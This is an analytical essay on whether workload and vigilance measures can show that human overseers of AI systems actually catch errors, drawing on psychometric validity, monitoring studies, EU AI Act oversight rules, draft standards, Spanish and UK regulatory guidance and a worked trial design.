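Under the current American standards for psychological testing, validity depends on whether evidence and theory support the way people interpret and use a test's scores. Psychologists once treated it as a property of the test itself. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* applies the current standards to workload. On this view, the NASA-TLX questionnaire could be valid for comparing two cockpit displays but invalid for concluding that oversight is effective.

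A score has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The case for the construct validity of workload scores is weak, because different measures disagree and researchers define workload differently. Hart and Staveland defined it as the cost to a person of achieving a particular level of performance. Under that definition, nobody can interpret a score without also knowing the performance. A reviewer who lets standards slip gets a better score because the work becomes less demanding.

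People also have reasons to adjust their answers, because rating their own workload means judging themselves. According to *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, a moderate rating at work can mean "I am fulfilling my duties" and a low one "I am goofing off my job". An overseer whose manager will read the form may well choose a moderate rating.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it stands for, here the detection of AI errors. A score can have construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure, without having criterion validity. Even a perfect measure of alertness might not predict error detection, because alert people may still fail to recognise a wrongful refusal.

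Incremental validity is what a score adds to the information an organisation already has. Suppose an insurer already knows how experienced each reviewer is. A questionnaire that only identifies the novices adds nothing, even if its scores correlate with hit rates.

Of the three, criterion validity matters most here, because the claim about oversight is a claim about errors caught.

### The study that would settle it

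To test whether workload and vigilance scores can stand in for error detection, a researcher would have to measure both the scores and detection in the same people, on the same AI errors, over realistic working hours.

Measuring alertness and missed errors in the same people matters because two averages can move together without being connected. If average alertness falls during a shift and misses rise, the people whose alertness fell most may still not be the ones who missed most.

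Using the same errors matters because detection skill may not carry over from one task to another. In *Stable individual differences in strategies within, but not between, visual search tasks*, Clarke, Irons and colleagues (2020) gave 64 people three search tasks. Each person's results were stable when they repeated a task, but doing well on one task did not predict doing well on the other two, even though all three involved looking for something on a screen. A score that predicts misses on one of these tasks could easily fail to predict who will approve a well-written but wrong medical summary.

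The study also needs many errors per person, because an unreliable hit rate hides real relationships. The correlation that a researcher observes is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the hit rate)

A weak correlation between workload scores and error detection can mean that the researcher measured detection badly. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the workload score is perfectly reliable, the observed correlation depends on the reliability of the detection score. At the European airport, 20 planted errors per person would have given a reliability of about 0.3, which would lower the observed correlation to about 0.27. With 214 errors and a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.45.

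The number of people matters too. If an insurer with 30 reviewers found a correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.07 and 0.60.

All this makes the study expensive, because validating workload and vigilance scores as a cheaper substitute requires measuring error detection directly in a large group. The scores save money only after that study, and only while the AI's errors and the overseers' work stay similar enough for its result to apply.

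### Do people with worse scores miss more?

The best figures on workload come from monitoring tasks without AI. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* collects correlations between NASA-TLX ratings and performance from studies with over 100 participants each. The table shows the correlations for detection, where a negative number means people with higher ratings detected less. On the performance scale, a high rating means people thought they had done badly.

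| Task | People | Overall workload | Own performance (high = poor) | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for visual signals, 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 | 0.24 |
| Watching for signals that require reasoning, 36 minutes | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| Watching for visual signals, 12 minutes | 342 | −0.01 | −0.42 | 0.23 |
| Detecting changes while supervising a simulated ground vehicle | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
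| Detecting threats in the same simulation | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.01 |

Overall workload scores were poor predictors of detection. They explained at most about 10% of the differences in detection, and essentially none in the largest study. In the vehicle simulation, which is the closest of these studies to overseeing an automated system, the overall score weakly predicted who missed changes but did not predict who missed threats.

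Unreliable detection scores can't fully explain why detection had no relationship with overall workload in the study of 342 people, because the same scores correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of their own performance.

The effort column suggests a better explanation. In the vigilance tasks, people who said they had tried harder detected more, and people who felt they had done badly detected less. Both answers raise the overall workload score, so adding them together cancels out much of what each could have predicted. *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) had already described the effort half of this problem. In its experiments, conditions that led people to invest more effort both improved performance and raised workload ratings.

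With AI, it would be risky for an employer to drop the other five scales and just ask overseers how well they did. An overseer who accepts a plausible wrong answer usually doesn't realize it, whereas someone watching for a flicker on a screen may know that their mind wandered. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers remained confident in most of the tasks where they had left the defect in place.

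A straight-line correlation could also miss a curved relationship. McWilliams and Ward draw performance against mental load as an upside-down U, with poor performance at both ends. If that is the real pattern, the correlation could be close to zero even though very low and very high scores both indicate poor detection. Researchers can check for this by comparing detection at low, middling and high scores, but they need enough people at the extremes.

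### A vigilance score against a direct test

Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, compared a vigilance score with a more direct test as predictors of how well the same 141 students found a rare target. The target was a letter T among 24 similar shapes. It appeared in only 10% of the displays, and when it did, the students found it about 40% of the time.

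To measure vigilance, the students were shown 410 letters over about 15 minutes and pressed a button whenever an X followed an A. They were scored on how well their accuracy held up from the first quarter of the test to the last. This score correlated at 0.29 with finding rare targets, but so did the score on a test of how many coloured squares people could remember, which has little to do with staying alert.

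The direct test used the same search displays, but half of them contained a T. Although the test had only 54 scored displays, scores on it correlated at 0.67 with success at finding rare targets.

The direct test alone explains 45% of the variation (the square of its correlation). Adding the vigilance score raises that to about 47%, based on the published correlations, so the vigilance score's incremental validity is about two percentage points. An employer who had already run the direct test would learn very little from also running the 15-minute letter task.

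The comparison favours the direct test because that test used the same kind of display in the same laboratory visit. But employers can also test overseers on the kind of output they review. There is some evidence that direct tests also predict performance at work. *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue* describes an earlier study in which US airport screening officers who did better in a search game were also quicker and more accurate at real checkpoints.

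The direct test ranked people fairly well, but it overstated how many rare targets they would find because half of its displays contained a target. The students found 58% of the targets under those conditions.

### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

A correlation of 0.3 is near the top of the range in the monitoring studies. If a workload or vigilance score correlated that strongly with the detection of AI errors, it would explain 9% (0.3²) of the variation in detection between overseers.

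An auditor might use the score to divide overseers into a better half and a worse half. If both the scores and the hit rates follow bell curves in the usual way, the share of overseers that the auditor puts in the correct half is

share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With r at 0.3, this gives about 60%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| Correlation | Variation explained | Overseers in the correct half |
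|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90% |

If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with error detection, then among 100 overseers, about 20 of the 50 weaker error detectors would score in the better half, and about 20 of the 50 stronger ones would score in the worse half. An organisation that retrained everyone in the worse-scoring half would therefore give about two in five training places to stronger error detectors.

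Even a perfect ranking of overseers would not show that oversight was effective, because a ranking only compares them with each other. If a team missed nine errors in ten, half of its members would still rank above the team's median.

### When one person's score changes

Comparing a person's measurements with their own baseline avoids some of these problems. People use rating scales differently, and their resting heart rates differ for reasons unrelated to work, so a change from someone's usual level might be more informative than the level itself.

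Workload ratings can track changes in one reviewer's error detection but mislead when used to compare reviewers. Suppose one reviewer rates the workload at 40 in a quiet week and catches 70% of errors, then rates it at 60 in a busy week and catches 50%. A colleague gives ratings of 70 and 90 in the same two weeks and catches 80% and then 60%. For both reviewers, the hit rate falls by 20 percentage points when the rating rises by 20 points, but the colleague reports a higher workload and catches more errors in both weeks. A manager who intervened whenever a rating exceeded 65 would leave the first reviewer alone in the busy week, at a hit rate of 50%, and intervene with the colleague in the quiet week, at 80%.

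A rise in one person's rating doesn't reliably indicate better or worse performance either. The person may perform better at first because they are trying harder, then worse later if they can't keep up the effort.

The evidence on changes within a person is somewhat more encouraging but seldom concerns missed errors. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* cites a driving simulation in which people's workload ratings rose and fell with how often they moved the steering wheel, a measure of activity. Sebastiani and colleagues' EEG index was only weakly related to response times on the red-circle test.

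Ficarella and colleagues used a simulated autopilot, which is closer to the overseer's job. Their volunteers blinked more over time. Their eyelids also seemed to close slightly, but this result became uncertain once the researchers allowed the trend to differ between volunteers. A warning system that interpreted drooping eyelids the same way in everyone could be wrong about many people.

### Less work and missed errors

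In these experiments, people looked for letters, signals or changes on a display, but an overseer of AI often has to find a mistake in something that looks finished and persuasive. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised by the medical information service epocrates, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some of the drafts contained errors. About 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, and 75% found them safe, but they sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

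In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous AI-generated drafts on average. Some drafts must therefore have been edited and sent with the error still in them, so a log that counted edits as evidence of checking would have overstated how well physicians checked.

These figures are for the whole group, so they don't show a correlation between how much relief a physician felt and how many errors that physician missed. Agreeing that a tool reduces workload is also different from filling in NASA-TLX, and the drafts may have saved effort compared with writing each reply from scratch. But a clinic that surveyed its physicians about workload would have gotten favorable results even though most errors got through.

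### Easier to disprove than to prove?

Some workload and vigilance scores, though not all, can show that oversight is bad but can't show that it is good.

Time is the workload measure that best stands in for error detection. At the prescribed four minutes per case, the reviewer in the earlier time-budget example could review only 105 of 200 cases. The other 95 therefore can't be getting the prescribed review, a conclusion that doesn't depend on a correlation between workload and error detection. If the reviewer chooses the 105 at random, catches 80% of the errors in them and approves the other 95 unread, the overall hit rate is 42%.

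Even this argument holds only if the four minutes are necessary. An employer could reply that the standard is too cautious, or that software directs reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. In Yan's experiment, very quick decisions were often right. An impossible time budget therefore proves that people aren't following the procedure, but showing that errors get through as a result requires defending the time standard or measuring the hit rate.

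Having enough time is only weak evidence that a reviewer is checking properly, because the reviewer may spend it on something else. A comfortable workload rating is weaker still, and can be a sign that the reviewer has stopped checking. Suppose that 60 of an insurer's 100 reviewers check properly and 40 have stopped. Half of those who check rate their workload as comfortable, as do 80% of those who have stopped. Only 30 of the 62 reviewers with comfortable ratings are then checking properly, so a comfortable rating lowers the probability that a reviewer is checking from 60% to 48%.

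The numbers are invented, but the direction depends only on whether people who have stopped checking are more likely to feel comfortable than people who haven't. That seems likely in many desk jobs, and it fits the low workload ratings that McWilliams and Ward report among drivers of partly automated cars.

A high workload rating doesn't disprove good oversight either. In the same invented example, 38 reviewers don't call their workload comfortable, and 30 of them check properly. In another workplace, many reviewers could be overwhelmed and failing. The auditor can't tell the two workplaces apart without measuring error detection.

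The asymmetry therefore comes from conditions that careful checking requires, such as enough time, access to the file and open eyes. If one of them was missing, no careful check took place. A questionnaire score or a slow response to a red circle can't show this, because people can check well or badly whatever their score.

### Scores as warnings and explanations

Defenders of workload and vigilance scores can reply that they never meant the scores to certify anything. A score might still warn a manager before errors get through, or help explain why they did, even though a good score doesn't prove that overseers are catching errors.

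The usefulness of a warning depends on how often it is right and what the manager does about it. Suppose an overseer works badly in 10 of every 100 hours, and a monitoring system flags 7 of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 good hours. Only 28% of its warnings (7 of 25) are right. That may be accurate enough to be useful if each warning leads to a short break or a second look at some recent decisions, but it would be a poor basis for discipline. The eye data in Ficarella and colleagues' experiment would do worse than this hypothetical system, since they predicted slow responses only slightly better than guessing.

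To serve as an early warning, a score also has to change before the hit rate falls. Most of the correlations above don't show this order, because they link scores and performance from the same session, often with ratings that people gave after finishing.

The choice of score also matters. NASA-TLX is poor at detecting boredom, which can produce either high or low ratings. McWilliams and Ward describe engagement questionnaires that people complete before and after a drive, with statements such as "my mind is wandering very much". Engagement fell during the drives, and in one study it fell further among drivers who used automation. However, asking people about their attention beforehand may change how they behave.

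Workload and vigilance scores are more useful once a direct test has found a problem. If a team's hit rate drops from 60% to 40% in the month that its workload ratings jump, overload is a plausible cause. The manager can then reduce the caseload and see whether the hit rate recovers. A modest correlation between the scores and error detection matters less here, because the manager uses the scores to decide what to try and judges the result by the hit rate.

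### Where would the pass mark go?

A regulator might still want a cut-off, such as a maximum workload score of 60. Human factors researchers call this a redline, the point beyond which performance deteriorates. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* sets out the conditions for justifying one. The questions have to suit the job, and people's wish to look good must not distort their answers. The ratings have to be statistically consistent with measuring one thing. The scores have to predict performance and objective signs of strain. Using the cut-off has to lead to a visible improvement, such as fewer errors.

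Workload scales have done best on the last of these, mainly because they have helped engineers improve aircraft. According to the paper, distorted answers and the statistical structure of the ratings are particularly difficult problems, partly because researchers have paid them little attention.

Using a cut-off score for workload or vigilance means predicting that people on one side of it will catch too few errors, so someone would first have to decide what hit rate is acceptable for AI oversight. Researchers would then have to find the score that best separates adequate from inadequate overseers in one group and confirm that it works in another. If performance suffers at both ends of the scale, they would need both a lower and an upper limit. A limit that works for reviewers of insurance claims might be useless for people who approve an AI agent's commands.

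Organisations already use some cut-offs for fatigue and time on task. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023) had air medical crews take a three-minute version of the red-circle test at different points in their duty schedules. The threshold for failure was 12 errors, counting both lapses and premature presses. This may be a sensible way to find crew members who need rest, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict how many wrong AI recommendations someone with 12 errors would accept, or whether someone with 11 would accept fewer.

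The EU's 20-minute limit on X-ray screening and Conklin and colleagues' uncalibrated workload thresholds for submarines are not based on evidence about who misses AI errors, so neither can serve as a pass mark for overseeing AI.

Of these measures, only a time budget has a natural limit, which is crossed when the work requires more time than the overseer has. An auditor can apply that limit without a validation study if the estimate of how long a proper review takes is sound.

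## What do regulators and draft standards ask organisations to test?

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but includes no test for this, so organisations have to look for one in technical standards and official guidance. Much of this material covers the conditions for good oversight, such as training and authority. Spain's AI agency comes closest to asking whether overseers catch errors, but even its guide sets no pass mark.

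### Checklists and experiments

In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues turn parts of Article 14 into three sample checklist items, which are paraphrased in the first column of the table. The other two columns show how an auditor might check each item on paper and what an experiment could measure instead.

| Checklist item | Proof on paper | Result of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
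| The overseer has received a warning about trusting the AI too much | A signed information sheet | Share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts |
| The overseer has had enough training to understand what the AI can and can't do | A course certificate | Whether the overseer catches errors where the AI is known to be weak |
| The overseer has a stop button | A demonstration of the button | Share of malfunctions in which the overseer presses it in time |

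Auditors could add more requirements to the checklist. Langer and colleagues mention specific skills and a maximum duration for oversight work, but point out that the number of possible requirements is infinite. A longer checklist would still cover only things that help people catch errors, without measuring how many errors they catch.

An experiment can measure that directly. It can also compare oversight designs, for example by giving two groups of overseers different explanations of the AI's outputs. But specialists in psychology or human–computer interaction are needed to plan it and interpret the results, and reliable conclusions often require several studies. The findings may not apply to other oversight jobs. People who oversee autonomous vehicles may have to stay vigilant for hours, while those who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning.

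Langer and colleagues leave open how often an organisation should repeat either kind of test. Signs of non-compliance might trigger a new checklist assessment, and an AI update or a change of staff might trigger a new experiment. The frequency greatly affects how much time testing takes. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer checks 100 a day, measuring that reviewer's hit rate to within about 14 percentage points takes 25 working days. If the provider updated the AI every month, a new version would arrive before the test ended.

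Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but it could miss poor oversight at organisations whose paperwork is in order. Unless the checklist also covered time, an insurer could get a clear pass for having qualified doctors with the authority to stop a refusal, even if they spent a second on each claim. To find such cases, an auditor would have to run experiments at some of the organisations that pass, chosen at random or because their AI can do serious harm.

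Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option. An organisation could abuse an experiment in the same way by setting the pass mark after seeing the results. Small businesses with no compliance department, on the other hand, may decide not to use AI at all if they can't tell what the law expects.

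Measuring an overseer's state can raise a further legal question, for example when an employer uses AI to detect tiredness from blinks. Langer and colleagues note that the Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions such as sadness in certain settings, but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue. Since fatigue can also be a symptom of depression, they ask whether detecting it would then be legal.

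### The draft European standard

The European Commission has asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act, including one on human oversight. A harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not meet those requirements.

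The test in the standard therefore determines what a provider must show to benefit from the presumption. The standard could require a measured hit rate, but if it accepted a warning in the manual instead, a provider could get the same legal protection without measuring one. A regulator who suspected that overseers were approving everything would then have to prove that the oversight was ineffective.

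The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is the third part of a standard on trustworthy AI. The topic originally belonged to the first part, and VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) still placed it there in February. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's page on the draft, gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October. Any stakeholder from a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment during such an enquiry, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

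If the enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a further formal vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes this as one of several exceptional measures to speed up the work. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from Luxembourg, shows prEN 18229-3 as still under development, while a related standard on quality management has already been published. The standard will create a presumption of conformity only once it has been published and the Commission has reviewed and listed it.

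The full draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes the table of contents separately. The table lists clauses headed "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". These headings show that the drafters considered the topics, but they don't specify what a provider has to do. "Testing for automation bias" could mean an experiment that shows overseers wrong outputs, which would provide evidence of their performance, or it could mean a questionnaire for overseers or an inspection of the interface.

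According to the page numbers, the clause on testing begins on the same page as the next section, so it is less than a page long. That leaves little room for details such as how many errors to plant and how to score the responses, unless the clause refers to another document.

DIN says the standard is also aimed mainly at organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, though the table of contents lists a section on measures for deployers to carry out. An insurer that bought a compliant system would still have its own duties under Article 26, and the provider's compliance would not show that the insurer's reviewers had enough time.

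An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard dated November 2025, one stage beyond the committee draft that Langer and colleagues mentioned. It is unclear from the standard's title whether its guidance concerns conditions, the overseer's state, performance or outcomes.

Following ISO/IEC 42105 would not create a presumption of conformity unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard. European standards bodies prefer to build on international standards, but only where they fit the law. The Commission has already asked for a new European standard on quality management because ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, has different goals and definitions from the Act.

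### Spain's forced errors

In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests testing overseers' performance with a "forced error" mode, which providers build into the system to make it produce some wrong outputs on purpose (AESIA, 2025). The deployer uses this mode before putting the system into service and again when training overseers, and analyses how people respond.

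In one of AESIA's examples, a system for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to recognise the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. This is stricter than counting how many errors the doctor catches, since a doctor who rejected the dose but entered another wrong one would fail. In a second example, an official has to notice that a proposed welfare payment doesn't match a family's income and needs.

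The guide does not specify how many errors to plant, how difficult they should be or how many an overseer has to catch. It also does not call for the deployer to count false alarms. A hospital could therefore report that a doctor had corrected eight out of ten planted errors without mentioning that the doctor had also changed a third of the correct doses.

AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because using them in live operation could cause real mistakes. Airports plant fictional weapons during normal work, but their software reveals the test before anyone acts on it. A separate test environment is safer, but people may be more careful when they know nothing they see is real. The test environment may also contain far more errors than normal work, which would probably inflate the hit rate.

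The guide also calls for training people and then assessing whether they have absorbed it. In the insulin example, AESIA recommends paying special attention to training and evaluation whenever the system gets new data or a new version of the model, which partly answers how often to repeat a test. But knowledge is only a condition for good oversight, so assessing it does not provide evidence of how well people actually oversee the system.

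AESIA lists 32 items of documentation that could help show compliance. The only item about forced errors is a set of manuals describing the forced-error mode. The list doesn't include overseers' results, so a provider could complete the documentation without ever switching that mode on.

AESIA also wants the system to record the action it proposed and the action the responsible person took, which is enough to calculate an override rate but not a hit rate. In the insulin example, staff also monitor how patients respond to treatment. Without a comparison, this evidence of outcomes can't show how much harm the doctor's review prevented. The guide recommends no measure of the overseer's workload, fatigue or alertness.

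### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Under UK data protection law, a decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*). If the decision also has a significant effect on someone, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest it.

The ICO says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. These are mostly conditions for oversight, while the ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, focuses more on the reviewer's behaviour. Under that guidance, a decision isn't solely automated if someone weighs up and interprets the automated result before applying it.

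According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO proposed that organisations regularly check for reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with an accurate AI.

The ICO's audit guidance comes closer to measuring performance. The options it lists for meeting its expectations include logging reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them, and testing the review process on a sample of decisions. An organisation can estimate how many errors reviewers miss if an expert rechecks the sampled decisions, but not if a manager only confirms that each reviewer wrote down a reason. The ICO also lists mystery shopping, which would test performance directly.

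The ICO is revising its guidance. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) introduces a draft dated 31 March, which will inform a statutory code of practice. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The revision responds partly to changes in the law, but ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

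Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They discuss a ruling by the EU's highest court about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. The court asked whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on the automated score, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

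### Who is responsible for automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. But the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and how accountable people are for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. For example, it can warn an insurer's reviewers about over-reliance, but it can't stop the insurer from giving each of them 3,000 claims a day.

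Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support, and Article 14 should help determine what is necessary. On this reading, which they call plausible, a deployer would have to address the causes of automation bias that it controls, even though Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a short notice about automation bias is not enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. In their view, a provider has to check whether its measures make people aware of the bias, and the measures should ultimately make it less common.

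This interpretation fits the law's purpose better than its wording. People can know about automation bias and still show it, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Under Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, a provider could therefore make every overseer fully aware of the bias and still break the law if the overseers kept approving wrong outputs.

The focus on one bias could also lead overseers to reject too many outputs. A provider might try to comply by having the system present its outputs as doubtful, so that overseers reject more of them. Overseers could then reject more outputs without getting better at telling good ones from bad ones, which signal detection theory describes as a shift in response criterion without a gain in sensitivity. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer would bear the cost of the needless rejections, which could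 also violate the rights of the people affected.

### How could anyone prove it?

Awareness is a state of mind, but courts have rules for proving states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make overseers aware of it. A provider that breaches its duty could face a substantial fine.

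A single bad decision would rarely be enough to show that a reviewer deferred to the AI. A reviewer who approves a wrongful refusal may instead have misread the file or lacked the knowledge to see the error. An experiment could separate these causes by comparing reviewers' decisions with and without the AI's recommendation, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect such experiments to be too slow and expensive for most legal disputes.

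A standardised test of automation bias would be cheaper, but nobody knows whether a useful one will emerge. Laux and Ruschemeier compare it with the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. Psychologists still disagree about how well that test predicts behaviour, which could weaken its results as evidence in court. A test of automation bias would face the same objection until someone showed that it predicted which wrong outputs people accept.

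For now, they consider expert testimony the only workable method. A psychologist could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and search the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. The EU's highest court relies heavily on evidence from the parties. In past cases involving uncertain science, it considered the experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

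This kind of testimony would be most convincing in extreme cases, such as decisions made too fast for anyone to have read the file. In other cases, the court would mostly use evidence about overseers' working conditions to judge whether they relied too much on the AI.

Proving bias also requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example from Langer and colleagues' work on signal detection. The provider states that any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. The AI invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

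An overseer who approves the shortlist may have trusted the AI too much, or may reasonably have decided that a difference of one person doesn't prove unfairness. The provider's 80% figure is not enough to tell which, because the overseer must follow EU non-discrimination law, which depends more on context than on statistics. A court could hardly find that automation bias caused a wrong decision without first establishing that the decision was wrong.

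Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than over-reliance. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep their measures up to date. An experiment on each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require anything so costly for every high-risk system. Instead, they propose a checklist of known causes of bias and remedies, verified by psychologists.

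## Do these measures belong in evaluations of oversight designs?

An organisation choosing between two oversight designs may want to run an experiment, even if no law requires one for every oversight arrangement. Langer and colleagues include the selection of overseers, their training and their working conditions in the design, as well as the interface. The experiment has to measure how many errors overseers catch. There is more disagreement about whether it should also measure how hard they find the work.

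### A trial of full review against sample review

Suppose an insurer has 40 reviewers, each responsible for 200 AI recommendations in a 420-minute shift, and 2% of the recommendations are wrong. Under full review, each reviewer checks all 200. Under sample review, software picks 80 for each reviewer to check, mainly those the AI is least certain about plus a few at random, and the other 120 take effect unchecked. If a proper review takes four minutes, full review needs 1.9 times the available time and sample review needs about three quarters of it.

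The insurer should assign reviewers to the two designs randomly. If reviewers chose, the most conscientious might prefer full review, and the trial would partly measure conscientiousness. The participants should be the people who normally do the job, working full shifts with their usual duties, because people in the 1993 flight simulator study caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do. The share of wrong recommendations should stay close to 2%, since people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Both groups also need the same productivity targets. Gaube and colleagues warn that targets that reward quick acceptance undermine oversight, so the effect of different targets could be mistaken for an effect of the design.

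One planted error per shift would give each reviewer 30 in six weeks and raise the error rate only to about 2.5%. The insurer has to plant these errors before the software picks the sample and give each a realistic certainty score. Putting them straight into the reviewers' queues would test the reviewers but not the software's sampling.

The table shows invented results per 1,000 recommendations, assuming that reviewers reject 5% of the correct recommendations they see and that a second check corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes.

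| | AI alone | Full review | Sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Errors among them | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| New errors created | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The insurer can fill in the AI-alone column without a third group of reviewers, by counting the errors that would have gone through without review. It would need another group to measure how well people do without AI, and that comparison matters if unaided review is a realistic alternative.

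Sample review has a hit rate of 60%, or 12 out of 20. An insurer that counted only the errors its reviewers saw would report 12 out of 15, or 80%, and ignore the 5 that the software left out of the sample. With these numbers, sample review leaves fewer errors than full review as long as the sample contains at least 9 of the 20. A random sample would contain 8 on average, so the software has to do only slightly better than chance. The bar is this low because the imaginary reviewers catch so many more errors when they have enough time, and the trial would have to confirm that real reviewers do too.

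Weighting errors by harm can reverse the ranking. Suppose 6 of the 20 errors are refusals of urgent treatment, each as harmful as ten ordinary errors, and the AI tends to be certain about them. Full review misses 3 of the 6 and sample review misses 5. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the total is 42 units with full review, 55 with sample review and 74 with the AI alone. The insurer should therefore set the weights before it sees the results.

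Forty reviewers may be too few. If their true hit rates typically differ by about 15 percentage points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 20 is about 11 points, which is more than the 10-point gap in the table. The insurer could instead have everyone work six weeks under each design, with half starting on full review and half on sample review. Comparing each reviewer's results under the two designs shrinks the margin to about 4 points if everyone responds to the change similarly. But reviewers may carry habits, such as skimming, from one design to the other.

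### Reading detection and workload together

Workload and vigilance are secondary outcomes in this trial. The insurer could ask reviewers to fill in the NASA-TLX after a few randomly chosen shifts, before they get any feedback. It could also calculate hit and false alarm rates for each hour of the shift. The table gives a likely reading of each combination. "High" and "low" workload are relative to the other design, because no score marks the point where workload becomes too high.

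| Detection | Workload | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | The design works, or the planted errors were too easy | Repeat the test later with harder errors |
| Good | High | Reviewers are making up for a demanding design with extra effort | Add staff or shorten shifts, and keep measuring |
| Poor | High | Reviewers have too much to do, or the interface gets in their way | Reduce the caseload and see whether detection recovers |
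| Poor | Low | Reviewers have stopped checking, defer to the AI or can't recognise the errors | Have them judge cases without the AI's answer |

An insurer that measured only detection couldn't tell the two poor results apart, and might hire more reviewers when the existing ones had stopped opening the files. It also couldn't tell the two good results apart, and might choose the design that will wear people out. But these explanations are only guesses, because reviewers can give a high rating when they are bored or feel they did badly. Each next step is therefore also a test of the explanation behind it.

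### How a full shift can reverse the result

Suppose the hit rates under the two designs change during the seven-hour shift as follows.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 71% | 64% | 57% | 50% | 43% | 36% | 29% | 50% |
| Sample review | 63% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 60% |

Full review would be 8 points better in a one-hour trial, but sample review is 10 points better over the whole shift. The total fall under full review is much larger than any in the airport or mammogram studies. A gentler decline could still reverse a smaller difference, and a half-hour trial can't rule that out.

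Hourly figures are less precise than the average. With 600 planted errors per group, each hour of the shift would have about 86, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points. That is precise enough to detect the steep fall in this example, but not a fall of a few points.

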